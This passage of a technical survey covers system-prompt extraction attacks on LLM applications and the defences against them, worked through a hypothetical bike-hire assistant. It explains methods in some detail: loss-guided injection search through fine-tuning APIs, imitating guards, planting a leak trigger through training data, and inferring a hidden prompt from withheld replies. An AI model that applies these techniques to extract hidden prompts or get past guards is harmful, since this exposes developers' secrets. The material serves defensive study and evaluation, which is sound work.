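Later research also works from text. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers a customer who sends several queries to an application and infers its system prompt from the replies. *PTP* (2026) trains its inverse model on reversed text, so that it predicts the previous token instead of the next one, and then fine-tunes it on pairs of prompts and replies. It defines success as finding any prompt that would make the target model produce the observed reply. Many different prompts would make Pia give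 the same opening hours, so this is a looser goal than finding Pia's actual prompt, but it may be enough for an attacker who wants to copy Pia's behaviour. They can run each candidate prompt on the provider's API and keep the one whose replies are most like Pia's.

No classifier that looks at single queries can stop this attack if the attacker asks the same sorts of question as real customers, because it flags both groups equally often. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it flags 1 per cent of the attacker's questions, and a stricter threshold blocks customers just as much as the attacker. The developer might notice one account asking sixty unrelated questions about bicycle hire, but not if the attacker spreads them over several accounts. Pia's eight-word filter doesn't help either, because the replies needn't quote the prompt.

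### A private version of the provider's model

Closed APIs often hide most token probabilities, which makes it harder to search for an attack automatically. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that a provider's fine-tuning service could give attackers a similar signal. Customers upload example inputs and desired outputs, and the service reports the loss during training so that they can see whether it is working. The loss is lower when the model assigns the desired outputs a higher probability. If training barely changes the model, the loss describes the original model, so an attacker can use it to compare candidate attacks.

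They tested this on two of Google's models with 40 prompt injections from a public benchmark:

| Version of the injection | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| With random changes | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| With changes guided by the loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The loss itself added about 21 percentage points on each model. Random changes also did well, partly because Labunets and colleagues counted the best version found over 45 rounds for each injection. Each search needed 90 training requests, which took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google didn't charge for fine-tuning at the time, so the total cost was under $10.

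The study left out prompt leakage, but its method should work there too. An attacker could measure how likely the closed model is to repeat a stand-in system prompt in response to a given query. PLeak searches for queries that raise the same likelihood, but it has to calculate it on a surrogate model. The attacker still wouldn't have gradients to guide which tokens to change, so the search would be slower, but the queries it found wouldn't need to transfer from another model.

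Providers have since made this harder. Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google in November 2024. By early April 2025, Google had raised the minimum learning rate (the size of each training step) and required at least four examples per batch, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single example. OpenAI had raised its minimum learning rate around January 2025. These limits also restrict honest customers, some of whom want small training steps, so providers can't tighten them indefinitely.

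By late 2026 a new attacker couldn't get access to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026. Those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft kept fine-tuning open for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but new customers had to join by 31 March 2026, and it promised to keep GPT-4o training available only until about the end of September.

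An attacker with an old account may therefore still be able to fine-tune models, but mostly old ones. When choosing a model for an application, a developer can check whether outsiders can fine-tune it. This check doesn't help with open-weight models, because anyone can calculate their loss and gradients directly.

### An imitation of the guard

If Pia's guard is neither public nor for sale, the attacker can try to train an imitation of it, as Yao and colleagues did with commercial systems.

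The imitation is most useful for training an attacking model. Reinforcement learning needs many queries, and Pia's guard would block and record most of them. If the attacker puts the imitation in front of a replica, they can train in private and give a high score only to queries that both pass the imitation and recover the prompt.

This training may exploit mistakes that only the imitation makes, so the attacker would still have to try some of the queries on Pia and might need to retrain the imitation on the results.

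### When a tenant can train the target model

One kind of attacker can train the model that receives the secret prompt. Suppose Pia's developer starts selling the assistant to other hire shops. The developer writes the system prompt and keeps it hidden, but lets each shop fine-tune its own version of the model on past conversations with customers. Each shop is then a tenant that can change the weights of a model that receives the developer's prompt.

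A dishonest model vendor could add training examples that teach the model to copy out the text before a message when that message contains some harmless phrase. The vendor wouldn't need to know the developer's prompt, since the examples could use any invented prompts.

There is little direct evidence for this case, but related attacks have worked. Labunets and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 malicious examples were enough to undo the safety training of OpenAI's GPT models. Models already know how to copy text, so training one to copy out its prompt probably takes no more examples than that. Providers can inspect the training data, but Labunets and colleagues also cite a way to hide malicious examples by encoding them.

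A developer could test each fine-tuned version with a dummy system prompt before attaching the real one. This would catch a model that leaks readily, but not one that leaks only in response to a phrase the developer doesn't know. It is safer to let tenants customise the assistant through settings or documents, and to keep the secret prompt away from any model they have trained. A tenant that runs the model on its own servers doesn't need to train anything, because it can read the prompt as it arrives.

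### Which defences lose their value?

| What the attacker trains | Defences that lose most of their value | Defences that can still help |
|---|---|---|
| A model that writes queries | Classifiers that recognise known attacks, and protective text tested only on a fixed list | Checks on replies |
| An inverter | Query classifiers, filters for copied words, random strings | Withholding token probabilities, and limits on how many questions one person can ask |
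| A private version of the provider's model | Hiding token probabilities on the ordinary API | Checks on replies, or a closed model that outsiders can't fine-tune |
| An imitation of the guard | Keeping the guard private | Retraining the guard often, and checks on replies |
| The model that receives the prompt | Protective text, the provider's safety training, and most guards | Keeping the secret prompt away from that model |

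Checks on replies help in three of the five cases, but an attacker who knows about a check can train against it too. LeakAgent's scoring rewards word-for-word copies, which Pia's eight-word filter would catch. An attacker who expected that filter could score any reply it would block as zero, and the rest by how much of the prompt's meaning a second model can recover from them. Nie and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't show how well a reply filter would work against such an attacker.

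The developer can protect the discount code in all five cases by taking it out of the system prompt. When a customer mentions a rival, Pia could request a code from the application, and ordinary software could issue one that works once. An attacker who recovered the whole prompt would learn that Pia gives discounts, but would not get a code that others could use.

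## Which defences written into the prompt hold up?

Pia's developer can keep the discount code out of the system prompt, but her rules still have to reach the model in some form. A developer who rents a closed model can send only text. They can add an instruction not to reveal the prompt, put a decoy before the real prompt, or append a protective suffix found by automated search. Whoever runs the model, which is the provider for a closed model or the host for an open one, can also replace the text with numbers that steer the model in the same way without spelling out any instructions.

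### Instructions and decoys

The simplest defence is a sentence telling the model to keep its instructions secret. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) gave good reason to doubt this defence. It described extracting supposedly secret system messages from Claude and Bing Chat, and judged such instructions inadequate.

Later results depend heavily on the model. Das and colleagues tested a safety instruction appended to the prompt, and a "sandwich" with safety instructions before and after it. With either defence, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 leaked no more than 1 per cent of the prompts. The small open model Gemma-2 still leaked 65 to 75 per cent with the single instruction and 19 to 68 per cent with the sandwich.

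The table's figures for the single instruction may be wrong, though. With the instruction in place, all three kinds of extraction query had the same success rate as one another on each model and collection of prompts. In one case on Falcon-3, for example, all three succeeded 78.70 per cent of the time. Three different attacks are unlikely to match to two decimal places every time, especially since their success rates on undefended models sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points. The sandwich figures do vary between attacks, and they show the same contrast between the GPT models and Gemma-2.

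Even the good results on GPT models depend on which extraction requests are used. *PSM* tested a plain instruction on GPT-4.1-mini, using prompts from one of the collections that Das and colleagues had used. Requests from one list, Raccoon, obtained a nearly complete copy of the prompt 49 per cent of the time, while requests from two other lists did so only 3 and 9 per cent of the time. Das and colleagues reported no successes on the full-sized GPT-4.1. The larger model may obey the instruction better, but a developer who had tried only the two weaker lists would have thought GPT-4.1-mini fairly safe too.

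The instruction looks even less effective when the attacker can make more attempts. *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker 193 requests from earlier papers and a trained model to pick the reply that probably contained most of the prompt. It counted a leak if the attacker recovered the meaning of even one sentence. On Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker succeeded against 95 to 100 per cent of prompts in each of five tasks, and adding the instruction didn't change the figure for any of them. However, the model is an old open one, and the measure is strict on the defence.

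*You Can't Steal Nothing* (2025) gives a plausible reason why. Providers train models to refuse requests that look like known extraction attempts, but they can't remove the ability to copy earlier text, because models need it to summarise or quote documents. The paper's attack guesses how the system prompt begins, so that the model continues from there, and avoids the words that usually trigger a refusal. Combined with an older technique, it recovered prompts from Llama-3-8B with an average similarity score of 8.43 out of 10, as judged by GPT-4o. A reminder not to disclose confidential information lowered the score only to 7.85. Clearly marking the user's message as a quotation, so that the model could tell it from the developer's text, lowered it to 7.89.

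Decoys do no better. *PSM* tested a decoy, placed before the real prompt, that told the model it was a superhero out to save the world. The attacker is supposed to mistake the decoy for the real prompt and stop. It reduced leakage slightly on GPT-4.1-mini, but increased it on GPT-4o-mini under all three lists of requests. A decoy leaves the real prompt in place, and an attacker who receives both texts from a bicycle shop's assistant can easily tell which is real.

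### Searching for a better suffix

People usually write these instructions by hand and try them a few times. *PSM* (short for Prompt Sensitivity Minimization) treats the wording as an optimisation problem. Given a system prompt $s$, it looks for a suffix $d$ that solves

$$\min_d\; L(s + d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(s+d)\ge \tau.$$

Here $L$ measures leakage, $U$ measures how useful the application remains, and $\tau$ is a floor on $U$, set at 0.9. The floor rules out a model that avoids leakage by refusing everything.

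To measure leakage, the method sends 50 extraction requests to the protected model. Each combines a distraction, a request to repeat the prompt and a request to format it in some way. For each request $a$, let $R_a$ be the share of the system prompt's words that appear in the reply in the right order. The worst case would be the largest $R_a$, but a search that saw only this number would get no credit for fixing 49 of the 50 leaks. The paper therefore uses a smoothed maximum:

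$$L = \frac{1}{10}\,\ln \sum_{a=1}^{50} e^{10 R_a}.$$

High values of $R_a$ dominate the sum, so the requests that recover the most words count most, but reducing recovery on the others still lowers $L$. If no request recovered any words, $L$ would be $\ln(50)/10 \approx 0.39$. The search may stop once $L$ falls below 0.65. That allows one request to recover up to about 64 per cent of the words if the other 49 recover nothing, or all 50 to recover about 26 per cent each.

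$U$ measures usefulness by comparing the model's replies to ordinary questions, with and without the suffix, against reference answers from GPT-4o. $U$ is 1 if the replies with the suffix are on average as close to the reference answers as the replies without it.

A language model then does the searching:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes five different suffixes.
2. The method computes $L + 100\,\max(0,\, 0.9 - U)$ for each one. A suffix with a usefulness of 0.85 gets a penalty of 5, which no reduction in leakage could make up for.
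3. GPT-4o-mini receives the ten best suffixes so far with their scores, and writes five new ones that build on what worked.
4. The second and third steps repeat for up to ten rounds.

A developer has to run the search only once per model, because the suffix is a short fixed text. If they change the model, they have to run it again, because the paper doesn't establish whether a suffix found on one model works on another.

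The table shows the results for 30 application-style prompts under the 59 Raccoon requests. A language model judged whether each reply contained a paraphrase of the system prompt, and the figures are averages over the requests.

| Model | No defence | Decoy | Plain instruction | Optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 39% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 41% | 51% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 32% | 11% | 4% |

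These large reductions don't seem to be an artefact of the scoring. The search counted shared words, but the suffixes also stopped paraphrases. When the attacker asked for the prompt in another language, the suffixes kept leakage below 10 per cent, whereas a filter for copied words hardly helped. The choice of measure matters a great deal for the undefended models, however. Counting only copied words would suggest that GPT-5-mini needed no defence, because only 2 per cent of its replies reproduced the prompt nearly word for word, but 42 per cent gave away its meaning.

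The evidence that the suffix does no harm is weaker. Usefulness stayed between 99.7 and 114.8 per cent of its original level, but the test compares the general meaning of replies to ordinary questions. The score might therefore barely change if the suffix made Pia answer in three sentences instead of two, or refuse to tell a customer what she can help with.

The search used none of the requests in the table, so the method wasn't simply fitted to the test requests. But the search did use requests to repeat and reformat the prompt, and Raccoon also includes formatting requests, so the two sets share a kind of attack. The paper warns that protection may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of attack, and leaves attacks over several messages to future work. Its attackers were also neither response-adaptive nor defence-aware. Even at an average success rate of 8 per cent, an attacker who sends all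 59 requests would succeed nearly five times per prompt on average, although the successes may be concentrated on a few prompts.

### A test with an adaptive attacker

*Just Ask* also tested defences written into the prompt, on four models that were near the frontier in January 2026. The simple defence was a one-sentence request that the model not share its configuration. The detailed defence, about 2,500 characters long, listed the agent's extraction techniques, including role play, requests for structured data, flattery and small requests that gradually grow. It also gave the model a fixed refusal to use whenever it recognised one of these techniques. The scores are cosine similarities between the recovered text and the true prompt.

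| Model | No defence | Simple | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction lowered the average by 6 per cent and the detailed one by 18.4 per cent. The slight rise on Claude Opus 4.5 with the simple instruction is probably noise. The detailed defence had an unusual advantage, because real defenders don't get a list of everything the attacker will try. The paper nevertheless describes 18.4 per cent as the practical upper bound on what a developer using a closed API can achieve with text in the prompt.

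The experiment can't support that. Testing two defences shows that the best possible defence is at least as good as the better of the two, but not how much better it might be. The researchers wrote both defences by hand and didn't search for improvements as *PSM* does. They argue for the limit on the grounds that stronger methods such as ProxyPrompt need access to the model's internals, which is true of ProxyPrompt but not of every method they left out. The limit would also have to cover only defences that keep the model useful, because otherwise a developer could beat 18.4 per cent by telling the model to answer every message with the shop's telephone number.

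The scores may also make the defences look weaker than they are, because the "secret" prompts were generic. Each gave the model's name and maker, principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and a list of things to refuse, such as help with violence or malware. The researchers had assembled this material from what they recovered in their campaign against 41 models, and a model could have produced most of those recoveries without any system prompt. Every score stayed above 0.5, which the paper takes as a sign that attackers can still extract substantial information, but some of that 0.5 may not have come from the prompt.

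The score of a model that has never seen the prompt is missing. If that baseline were 0.50, the undefended models would score 0.219 above it and the models with the detailed defence 0.087 above it, so the defence would have removed 60 per cent of the real leakage instead of 18. With a lower baseline, the true effect would be smaller. The problem would also be smaller with Pia's prompt, because no model would mention bicycles or WHEEL15 by default.

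The detailed defence could also make the model refuse ordinary customers. It tells the model to refuse when it detects any of a list of techniques, including urgency, compliments and requests for translation. A tourist who says Pia has been wonderful, mentions that the train leaves in ten minutes and asks her to repeat her answer in German has used all three. A good model would probably still answer, but the developer should check before using such a list.

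### Why the two studies disagree

The optimised suffix in *PSM* cut judged leakage on GPT-5-mini from 42 to 8 per cent, a fall of 81 per cent. The better defence in *Just Ask* cut average similarity by 18 per cent. Much of the gap between those two falls could come from how they were calculated, since one is in judged leakage and the other in average similarity. The suffix may also be a better defence, or the adaptive attacker in *Just Ask* may have beaten a kind of defence that only looks strong against fixed lists of attacks.

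Suppose that a reply which gives away the prompt has a similarity of 0.9 to it, and that a reply which doesn't has a similarity of 0.6, because it is still about the same business. If 42 per cent of replies give the prompt away, the average similarity is

$$0.42 \times 0.9 + 0.58 \times 0.6 \approx 0.73.$$

If a defence reduces the 42 per cent to 8, the average similarity falls to about 0.62, a drop of 14 per cent. So the same defence, facing the same attacker, could be reported as a reduction of 81 per cent or 14 per cent. The values 0.9 and 0.6 are invented, but similarity scores for texts on the same subject rarely come close to zero, so the effect occurs with real scores too.

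The yes-or-no judgement has the opposite weakness, because the judge had to score any recovery that didn't fully preserve the original's meaning as 0. An attacker who learned that Pia gives discounts to people who mention rivals, but missed the two-sentence limit, might count as a complete failure. A suffix that reduced full disclosures to partial ones would therefore look very effective on this measure.

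The attackers differed too, since only the *Just Ask* agent adapted to replies and could spread a request over several messages. The paper reports that the agent's multi-message techniques did 40 per cent better than single messages on defended models. The agent would therefore probably get more than 8 per cent against an optimised suffix, though this result doesn't show how much more.

The choice of model probably matters less than one might expect. One study used small, cheap models and the other used large ones, and all of them have since been overtaken. Even so, the detailed instruction lowered similarity by 15 to 22 per cent on four models from four companies, and the optimised suffix brought judged leakage down to single figures on all three models it was tested on. A plain instruction was much less consistent, cutting judged leakage by about a seventh on GPT-4.1-mini and by more than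 half on GPT-4o-mini, so a developer who relies on one should test it again after every change of model.

Since the attacker, measure, model, secret and defence all changed at once, the published figures can't show how much each contributes. A useful experiment would run the adaptive agent on the same application prompts, once with a handwritten instruction and once with an optimised suffix, and score every recovery with both measures. Until someone reports such a result, it is reasonable to think that an optimised suffix protects better than a handwritten instruction, but not that the 8 per cent figure would hold against an attacker who adapts.

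### Replacing the words with numbers

A defence written in words leaves the secret in the model's context and relies on the model not to copy it. The alternative is to give the model something it can follow but that would be useless to an attacker if copied.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Zhuang and colleagues keep the embeddings of the user's message but replace those of the system prompt with a *proxy*, a set of embeddings that corresponds to no text. They start with the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens and use the model's gradients to adjust them. With the finished proxy, the model should answer ordinary questions as it did with the real prompt, but if someone asks for the instructions, it should produce a harmless sentence chosen in advance.

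Let $e$ be the embeddings of the real prompt and $\tilde e$ those of the proxy. The method minimises

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} \ell\big(f_{e}(q),\, f_{\tilde e}(q)\big) \;+\; \ell\big(f_{\tilde e + p}(q'),\, t\big),$$

where $Q$ is a set of typical customer questions, $f_e(q)$ is the model's reply to $q$ with embeddings $e$ in place, and $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the second model's output comes to match the wanted text. In the second term, $q'$ is a simple request for the instructions and $t$ is the harmless sentence. The extra text $p$ tells the model to comply with such requests. It seems odd to train a defence while encouraging leaks, but if the model just refused during training, the method would learn nothing about what the proxy gives away. The developer removes $p$ before using the proxy.

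The proxy was a strong defence against the 193 requests that had defeated the plain instruction. Zhuang and colleagues tested 88 prompts on each of three open models, and the attacker recovered a sentence's meaning in 14 of the 264 cases. Twelve of the 14 were prompts for sorting sentences by sentiment, where there is little to learn beyond the task itself. The applications kept between 93 and 101 per cent of their original performance. Part of the protection comes from the difficulty of turning the proxy's embeddings back into words. They lay far from those of any real token, with a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to the nearest one, so even a model that tries to write out the proxy cannot do so accurately.

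Prompt Obfuscation, which Pape, Mavali and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025, uses a similar idea and comes in two versions. The "soft" version learns embeddings, so it needs a host that accepts them. The "hard" version learns a string of ordinary tokens that looks like nonsense but has the effect of the original prompt, so a developer could send it through any API that takes text. The string is hard to find because methods of this kind often need access to the model's weights, as *PSM* points out. A developer on a closed API would have to search on an open model and hope the string works on the closed one. Pape and colleagues tested three ways of reversing the obfuscation, both with black-box access and with access to the model's internals, and reported that realistic attackers learned nothing meaningful.

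Zhuang and colleagues compared their method with a version that keeps only the first term of the formula. That version protected 81 per cent of the prompts, compared with 95 per cent for the full method. So most of the protection came from moving to embeddings, and the training against disclosure added the rest. They describe the reduced version as similar to Prompt Obfuscation, but they did not test Pape and colleagues' system itself.

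*You Can’t Steal Nothing* proposes SysVec, which removes the system prompt from the context. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, $h$, that represents the text so far. SysVec adds a fixed vector $v$ to this list at one layer, so the next layer receives $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. To find $v$, the researchers collected 800 questions for each application and recorded two replies to each, one with the system prompt and one without. They then adjusted $v$ to make the replies given with the prompt more likely and those given without it less likely.

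SysVec had the lowest leakage of any defence the paper tested on five leaked prompts for custom versions of ChatGPT. It reduced the combined attack's score on Llama-3-8B from 8.43 to 3.56. PLeak's attack queries scored even lower, and optimising them on a surrogate identical to the target made little difference, with a score of 2.03 on the same model. The model had no stored wording to copy, so its replies described the prompt in different words each time, and PLeak found little shared text when it compared them. The lowest possible score was 1, so the attacker still learned something, probably the subject and the general style.

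Replies with SysVec were about as good as with the written prompt, scoring 7.32 against 7.35 on Llama-3-8B, while the model without a prompt scored 3.49. Fine-tuning the same behaviour into the model's weights leaked about as little but gave worse replies, scoring at most 5.84. On questions written by a different model, SysVec scored 0.08 to 0.37 points lower across the three models, which suggests that its performance depends somewhat on how well the 800 questions represent real customers.

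But *You Can't Steal Nothing* also acknowledges that the vector loses the prompt's exact wording. This helps secrecy but is a problem for Pia, who has to write WHEEL15 and not WHEEL16. Web addresses, prices and legal wording raise the same problem. A host could keep such details in an ordinary text prompt and put only the general rules in the vector, but that would expose the details again. Zhuang and colleagues describe a similar division, adding non-sensitive text after the proxy, and found that this worked without a new search. Their proxy has one embedding for every token of the original and can apparently hold more detail, since it preserved long worked examples in mathematics.

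None of this helps a developer on a closed API, which accepts text but doesn't let customers insert their own embeddings or change a hidden layer. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that providers could offer to optimise prompts for customers, much as some have offered fine-tuning, but the developer would then depend on the provider for the defence. Someone hosting an open model can use these defences now, but should guard the proxy or vector as carefully as the prompt text. A thief who copies either one from the server can load it into the same open model and have a working Pia without knowing her instructions.

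### What changes with the attacker

Defensive text in the prompt is worth including against an attacker who pastes in a request from the internet. It adds little overhead, and an optimised suffix stopped most of the published requests on every model in the *PSM* tests. A plain instruction works on some models but not on others.

The *Just Ask* results are the better guide for a response-adaptive attacker. They suggest that even a long, well-informed instruction leaves some of the prompt's meaning exposed, though the generic prompts make it hard to say how much. Such an instruction slows the attacker somewhat and leaves more queries in the developer's logs. The proxy and SysVec should do better, since rewording a request doesn't put the missing text back into the context. Zhuang and colleagues report that the proxy also withstood attacks over several rounds and attacks they call adaptive.

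An attacker who knows about the defence can practise on suffixes like Pia's without knowing hers, because the code for *PSM* is public. They could write prompts for imaginary shops, generate twenty suffixes with the same code, look for requests that beat ten of them on a replica, and test those requests on the other ten. Each suffix takes up to about 2,500 extraction queries to produce, so all twenty take up to about 50,000, none of which go to Pia. A request that beats most of the suffixes it wasn't designed for has a good chance against hers. This attack is hypothetical, but Nasr and colleagues broke three defences that add text to the prompt and had also looked strong against fixed attacks. The developer of a public application should expect a similar result for a suffix.

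The same attacker would have no text to copy from a proxy or a vector, so they would try to recover Pia's behaviour through ordinary questions instead. Neither method prevents this, because both make the model answer customers just as it did before.

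## Which defences that screen queries and replies hold up?

Many developers write defensive text into their prompts, but the prompts still leak. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (June 2026) tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and platforms run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The researchers collected extraction requests from open security communities and sent each one to every application ten times. They counted leaks in 1,064 applications, or 89 per cent. The rate was at least 81 per cent on every platform.

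The researchers couldn't see the true prompts, so they asked the developers they could reach to confirm leaks. In other cases, they counted a leak if at least seven of the ten replies agreed in meaning and two researchers accepted the result. The campaign against 41 models showed that agreement between replies doesn't prove a leak. But these applications did have hidden prompts, and some recovered texts contained details that a model would be unlikely to invent, such as a travel planner's access key for a mapping service. About 1.6 per cent of the leaking applications exposed credentials like this.

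About 52 per cent of the leaking applications had an instruction to keep the prompt secret. This doesn't show whether such instructions help, because outsiders can't read the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak, and nearly all of those may have had one too.

The study proposes its own defence, AREA, for the companies that run such platforms. It found that when a model begins to reply, attention (the weights that determine how much each earlier token affects the next) shifts from the defensive instruction towards the attacker's query. AREA adds a short run of learned embeddings after the instruction to shift attention back. The paper reports that AREA resists leakage about as well as SysVec and Prompt Obfuscation, with average usability more than 33 per cent higher. Like those two defences, it needs a host that accepts embeddings. A developer on a closed API has to put any further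 protection outside the model, in a guard that reads the queries, the replies or both.

### Filters that look for the prompt in the reply

The simplest defence that screens replies uses ordinary code to compare each one with the system prompt. It needs only the prompt and the finished reply, so a developer can run it on any API. *PSM* tested a filter that withholds any reply containing five consecutive words of the prompt. The table gives the share of attempts that a judging model counted as leaks, first for the ordinary Raccoon requests and then for the same requests with an added demand to reply in another language.

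| Model | Ordinary requests, no defence | Ordinary requests, filter | Another language, no defence | Another language, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 18% | 35% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 3% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 5% | 17% | 11% |

On GPT-4.1-mini, leakage with the filter rises from 3 to 48 per cent when the attacker asks for a translation, because a French version of an English prompt rarely contains five consecutive words from the original.

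The filter was also weak against ordinary requests to GPT-5-mini, 18 per cent of which still leaked the prompt. Leaks from that model usually paraphrased the prompt, so there was less copied text to catch. A developer who changes models may therefore lose much of the filter's protection.

A filter could compare meanings instead. Jiang, Jin and He (2024) tried this in *PromptKeeper* by measuring the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each reply and the prompt. It worked better than defences that act on the query, but it had trouble with translations because the embedding model was trained mainly on English. Using a multilingual model or translating every reply before the comparison should help. A harder problem is that Pia's prompt and her ordinary replies are both about bicycle hire, so a threshold strict enough to catch a loose paraphrase of the prompt might also catch a legitimate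 description of the shop.

Even exact matching has false positives. If a customer asks Pia who she is, she may well reply that she is "Pia, the assistant of a bicycle hire shop". Her eight-word filter would withhold that reply because it repeats eight consecutive words of her prompt. The developer can exempt phrases that customers are supposed to see, though this takes some care with every new version of the prompt.

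### Replacing a reply instead of refusing

A guard that withholds replies can reveal the prompt. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an email assistant whose prompt limited drafts to 100 words. The attacker told the assistant to repeat a sentence stating a guess at the limit, trying values across a range such as 20 to 200. The assistant repeated the sentence when the guess was far from 100, but when it was close, the guard treated the reply as a leak and returned nothing. The missing replies therefore showed the attacker where the limit was.

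The five-word filter has the same weakness. An attacker who knows four consecutive words of Pia's prompt and has a list of 100 words that might come next can try to get Pia to write out 50 of the possible five-word phrases. If the filter withholds the reply, the right word is one of those 50. Halving the list each time finds the word in about seven queries, since $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$, and the attacker can then move on to the next word. Pia may refuse to write such lists, and the right word may not be among the 100, but any withheld reply still reveals that the prompt contains one of the listed phrases.

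PromptKeeper avoids this by replacing suspicious replies. When it flags a reply, the application reruns the query with a dummy prompt that has roughly the length and form of the real one but only generic instructions. In the email example, the assistant then repeated the attacker's sentence whatever number it contained, so the attacker learned nothing from the pattern of replies.

To decide which replies to replace, PromptKeeper measures how predictable each reply is when the system prompt is present. In the notation used earlier, the measure is the average log-probability of the reply's tokens:

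$$M(r) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(r_t \mid s, q, r_1,\ldots,r_{t-1}).$$

Before deployment, the developer collects replies that the model gave with the prompt, and replies that it gave without the prompt to queries unrelated to it. Each collection yields a distribution of $M$, with densities $g_{\text{with}}$ and $g_{\text{without}}$. For each new reply, the guard computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{g_{\text{with}}(M)}{g_{\text{without}}(M)}$$

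and passes the reply only if $\Lambda$ is below a cut-off. The developer sets the cut-off so that only a share $\alpha$ of leaking replies would pass. Jiang and colleagues mostly used $\alpha = 0.05$. A standard result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that no other test of $M$ with the same $\alpha$ would pass more of the harmless replies, provided that the two densities are right.

PromptKeeper was tested on Llama-3.1-8B with 79 real prompts from GPT Store applications and 16 extraction requests from earlier work. On a scale where identical texts score 100, the average similarity between the replies and the true prompt was 91.0 with no defence and 73.1 with PromptKeeper. A model with no system prompt scored 73.2, so PromptKeeper removed all the leakage that this measure could detect. *Just Ask* did not include this baseline in its tests.

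PromptKeeper also helped against output2prompt, an attack that guesses the prompt from replies to ordinary questions and that few guards affect at all. It cut the attacker's score from 90.9 to 85.0. The baseline was 83.0, so this removed about three quarters of the attacker's advantage. On Mistral 7B, it removed closer to three fifths.

A guard can hide the prompt's influence on ordinary replies only by removing some of it, which can make the application less useful. Jiang and colleagues estimate the distribution for leaking replies from the model's replies to real-world queries with the prompt in place. Taken literally, $\alpha = 0.05$ would then pass only 5 per cent of such replies and replace the rest with generic ones, so Pia would rarely reply in character. They report that their applications still followed their prompts well, so the test presumably worked differently in practice. But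 *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* reports that PromptKeeper, which it tested as its example of output detection, gave stronger protection than instructions in the prompt but made the applications less usable.

A defence-aware attacker could probably still detect some replacements. They might ask Pia to repeat a guess about her rules and sign with her name. A reply generated from a generic dummy prompt would lack the name, so the attacker would learn as much from the missing signature as from a refusal. To counter this, the developer can put public details such as the name in the dummy prompt. Running the query twice also takes longer, which the attacker may notice. PromptKeeper's version for streamed replies reduces the delay by testing the text as it appears and, if needed, switching to the dummy prompt partway through.

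PromptKeeper is hard for a third-party developer to use, mainly because its test needs token probabilities. Some closed APIs return these for text the model has just generated, which might be enough to score a new reply. But the developer also has to calibrate the test on chosen replies, including ones the model wrote without the prompt. According to Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI's API in 2024 gave probabilities for the top five choices at each generated token and couldn't score a reply supplied by the customer, so they tested only open models. They suggest estimating the probabilities with a surrogate model but leave this to future work. For now, PromptKeeper suits a provider or someone hosting an open model better than a developer using a closed API.

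The test also works best with a fixed prompt. An application that writes a new prompt for every query, for example by adding retrieved documents, would have to recalibrate the test each time. If the application chooses among a few templates, the developer can calibrate the test for each one in advance.

### Screening one query at a time

A guard on queries needs only the query and the ability to block it, so an outside vendor can run one. Blocking a query also saves the compute needed to answer it. But the guard has to recognise an attack before there is a reply to show whether it worked.

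*Proxy Barrier* (2025) first sends each query to a second language model, the proxy, which is told only to repeat its input. The proxy should repeat an ordinary question, such as one about opening hours, word for word. A query designed to override a model's instructions may also override the proxy's, causing it to do something else. The defence treats any failure to repeat the query as a sign of attack and blocks the query before it reaches the application's model. The paper claims up to 98.8 per cent effectiveness with a suitable pairing of proxy and target model, and the method works entirely through APIs.

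The test can catch only queries that affect the proxy. A polite question about what Pia can't help with doesn't override any instructions, so the proxy would repeat it and the guard would let it through. A defence-aware attacker could also run both models privately to search for a query that the proxy repeats and the target follows. Nasr and colleagues used a similar approach successfully against Data Sentinel, which also checks whether a model can still carry out a repetition task.

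Classifiers are more common. The October 2026 paper *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* presented AdvGuard and compared it with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's LLM Guard, which anyone can download. The researchers mixed extraction queries with five collections of legitimate ones. The table shows the share of extraction queries each guard caught, as a range over the five collections.

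| Source of the extraction queries | Prompt Guard 2 | LLM Guard | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* | 94–97% | 92–96% | 91–100% |
| PromptFuzz | 91–95% | 93–95% | 93–100% |
| PLeak | 57% | 77–78% | 94–99% |
| LeakAgent | 35% | 71–72% | 94–100% |

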